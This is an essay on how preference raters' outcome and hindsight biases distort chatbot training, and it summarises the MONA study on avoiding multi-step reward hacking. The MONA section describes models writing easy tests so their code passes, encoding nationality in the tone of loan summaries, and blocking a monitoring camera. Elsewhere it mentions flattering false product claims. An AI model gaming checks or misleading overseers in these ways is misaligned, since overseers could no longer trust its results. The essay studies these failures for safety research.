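| Sound advice ends badly | Reckless advice ends badly | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 39 |
| 4% | 10% | 270 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,240 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 22,700 |

Luck of this kind is a bigger problem for the rater than for the reward model. If many raters prefer whichever response ended better and leave out ties, about 73% of their labels will favour the doctor response. A reward model fitted to thousands of these labels will score it about one point higher than the honey response. A single rater, who may see only a few dozen cases, can easily draw the wrong lesson.

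People don't seem to allow fully for luck when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

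This is outcome bias, which means letting a decision's result affect how we judge the decision, even though the result adds nothing to what the decision maker could have known. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they ought to consider outcomes. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

In another experiment, 40 people judged choices between gambles and sometimes learned what the rejected option would have paid. One man took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 when they learned the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned it would have paid $300. Across all the gambles, the rejected option's outcome shifted ratings by an average of 5.0 points, and the chosen option's outcome shifted them by 9.9. So when people saw both outcomes, their ratings depended on the luck of the rejected option as well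 as the chosen one.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment, on medical decisions, with 692 people online and found the bias again.

Preference raters have more reason to judge by outcomes than these participants, who knew the odds. A rater who doesn't know how often honey fails should treat each outcome as some evidence about it, as Baron and Hershey accept. But it is a mistake to treat one outcome as strong evidence, or to let it override well-established odds.

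### Remembering a better forecast

Learning an outcome can also change what raters think they knew beforehand. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) had people read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read no outcome, while others read that one of four possible outcomes had happened, which was often untrue. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

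Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Readers who believed the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the result. Across all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, people rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, an effect known as hindsight bias. In a second experiment, he told people the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

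The paper is famous, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts. One from 2021 found the bias among 890 people, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The catalogue records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures.

If raters do have this bias, full feedback may not reduce their overconfidence. Suppose a rater gives the chosen response a 60% chance of being better, and learning the result adds 11 points to the probability they remember giving the actual outcome. The rater will remember giving the chosen response 71% if it does better, or giving the rejected one 51% instead of 40% if that does better. A rater who was right 60% of the time would therefore remember favouring the better response every time. Fischhoff's figures come from events with four possible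 outcomes, so the size of the effect could be quite different for pairs, but a bias in this direction would make it harder for raters to learn from their mistakes.

### Harms that appear in neither outcome

Suppose someone with a cold gets two responses, one recommending rest and the other recommending leftover antibiotics. The patient would recover within a week either way. But unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread, and that harm comes later, falls mostly on other people, and is tiny for any one course of treatment. A rater could see everything that happens during the week in both cases and still miss the harm.

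Each of these features is enough to hide a harm:

- **Late harms.** If harms arrive at a steady rate with an average delay of two years, a two-week follow-up will catch about 2% of them, and a one-year follow-up about 39%.
- **Harms to others.** The neighbours kept awake by the barking dog are not in the conversation, and nobody asks them to rate the advice.
- **Thinly spread harms.** If a kind of response causes one serious harm in 10,000 uses, a rater who follows 1,000 uses has about a 10% chance of encountering even one, assuming somebody records it.

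More feedback can then make raters more confident in a judgement that ignores the harm. Suppose patients who take the leftover antibiotics report a quicker recovery in 60% of the pairs where the two responses differ, perhaps because taking a pill is reassuring. That lead over an even split is two standard errors after 100 such pairs and more than six after 1,000. The rater would have strong evidence about how patients feel after a week but none about antibiotic resistance.

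Developers can record more than the user's own result. They could contact users again after a year, ask the people around them, or count how often a response leads to an unnecessary prescription. These measures help only with harms that somebody has already thought of.

A rater who judges responses by reading them, without seeing outcomes, can at least think about resistance or the neighbours. Seeing outcomes might crowd out these concerns. For example, a rater who once worried about resistance might stop worrying after watching 50 people get over their colds. Baron and Hershey found some evidence that an outcome draws attention to the arguments it seems to support, although the effect appeared in only some of their cases.

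### Training a model on what raters can see

If a developer trains a chatbot on the choices of a rater who overlooked a hidden harm, the chatbot can learn to give responses that exploit that oversight. The chatbot that wrongly dismissed the cheaper dishwasher is a small example, because partial hindsight would not have exposed its error.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a more elaborate version of the problem. They study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its developers would not want. They are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can look harmless while it sets up a later one.

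In the main example, a language model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the earlier test-writing step some of the reward for the code. The first model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then code that passed them. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

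Programs that pass their tests without working would fool even a rater who sees both outcomes. The rater could run two programs, see both pass, and learn nothing about whether either one works.

### Approval without outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of hindsight feedback. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), an overseer, who could be a preference rater, judges each action by how useful it seems likely to be, without seeing what it led to. The developer then trains the model to choose the action with the highest immediate score:

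$$\text{score} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

The first term is any immediate reward for the action, and the second is the overseer's approval. Rewards from later steps don't count, so writing easy tests earns the model nothing extra when its code later passes them. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same scores for both.

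| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Easy tests and poor code | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Nationality hidden in the wording of the summary | Decisions unaffected by nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Camera blocked, both boxes pushed in | One box pushed in |

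In the loan task, the researchers made nationality predict the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way wrote warmer or cooler summaries depending on nationality, and its decisions then matched the tone. For a Welsh teacher, it praised the ratio of expenses to income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned of "very little disposable income".

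In a variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced the approval score with the quality of a simulated loan decision, which a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. Reward hacking came back because the model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary. The same could happen in simulated hindsight with any simulated user who reads a chatbot's replies before acting.

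These experiments used automated scores in place of people, so they don't show how well human raters would approve actions. The language model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is old and small by current standards, and the researchers had to tell it to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In one run of the loan task, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results barely changed, so the experiment is weak evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide nationality. Another test, with bidding agents, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the stable collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

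### What each approach gives up

MONA doesn't protect against a reply that misleads the overseer in a single step. A chatbot that falsely describes a television as 8K earns approval as soon as the rater believes it. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't solve this kind of flattery, and they credit Liang and colleagues with addressing it. But they argue that hindsight may allow longer and less visible reward hacks, so for future models with superhuman abilities it would be safer to keep foresight and solve single-step problems by other means, such as giving overseers better help.

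MONA also reduces performance. Almost by definition, a model trained this way earns less measured reward than one trained on full results. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that looked good would probably have trained the program not to play it.

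How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. The researchers prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval score reflects perfect foresight. In the box-pushing task, they added noise to the score to imitate poor foresight. The model then had to count rewards from more of the later steps to do the task well, which made reward hacking more likely. For current systems, they recommend better monitoring instead of MONA.

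Hindsight feedback doesn't rely on the rater's forecast, but it gives up protection against plans that succeed only on what the rater can see. Whether to use it therefore depends on whether the rater's forecasts or the visible outcomes are the better guide. Outcomes seem clearly better for judging a television with a feature that anyone can check. But when software writes its own tests, an experienced programmer's opinion of the tests may be more informative than the fact that they all passed.

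### Writing the forecast down first

Telling raters to ignore luck or hindsight probably won't be enough. Fischhoff's readers couldn't set aside an outcome when he asked them to, and Baron and Hershey's students showed a bias that they thought was wrong.

Recording the rating before the outcome looks more promising. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, each of the 20 students saw every medical case twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one, with other cases in between. They gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. This suggests that people can stick to an earlier judgement even when the outcome changes, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that. A record also prevents the rater from misremembering a 40% forecast as 51%. The experiment by Lebreton and colleagues can't show how much recording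 the rating first helps, because people stated their confidence before the outcome in every condition.

Another remedy, as with substitution audits, is to show raters totals instead of single cases. A summary of 270 skin infections would typically show about 26 in which only the doctor's treatment worked and 10 in which only the honey did, which is much harder to misread than one allergic reaction. The closest test is probably Haffke and Hübner's work on lotteries, in which messages based on average payoffs helped people far more than single outcomes did. But those messages also told people outright that they had chosen wrongly, which a table of totals would not do.

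A written forecast would also let developers train the chatbot on the rating made before the outcome and use the outcome only to teach the rater. No response would then earn a better rating because of its own visible results. The chatbot's past results would still influence later ratings through what the rater had learned, so some of the pressure towards visible success might return over many rounds. Having the rater practise on another model's responses would weaken this influence, but the rater might then learn to spot faults that the chatbot in training doesn't have.
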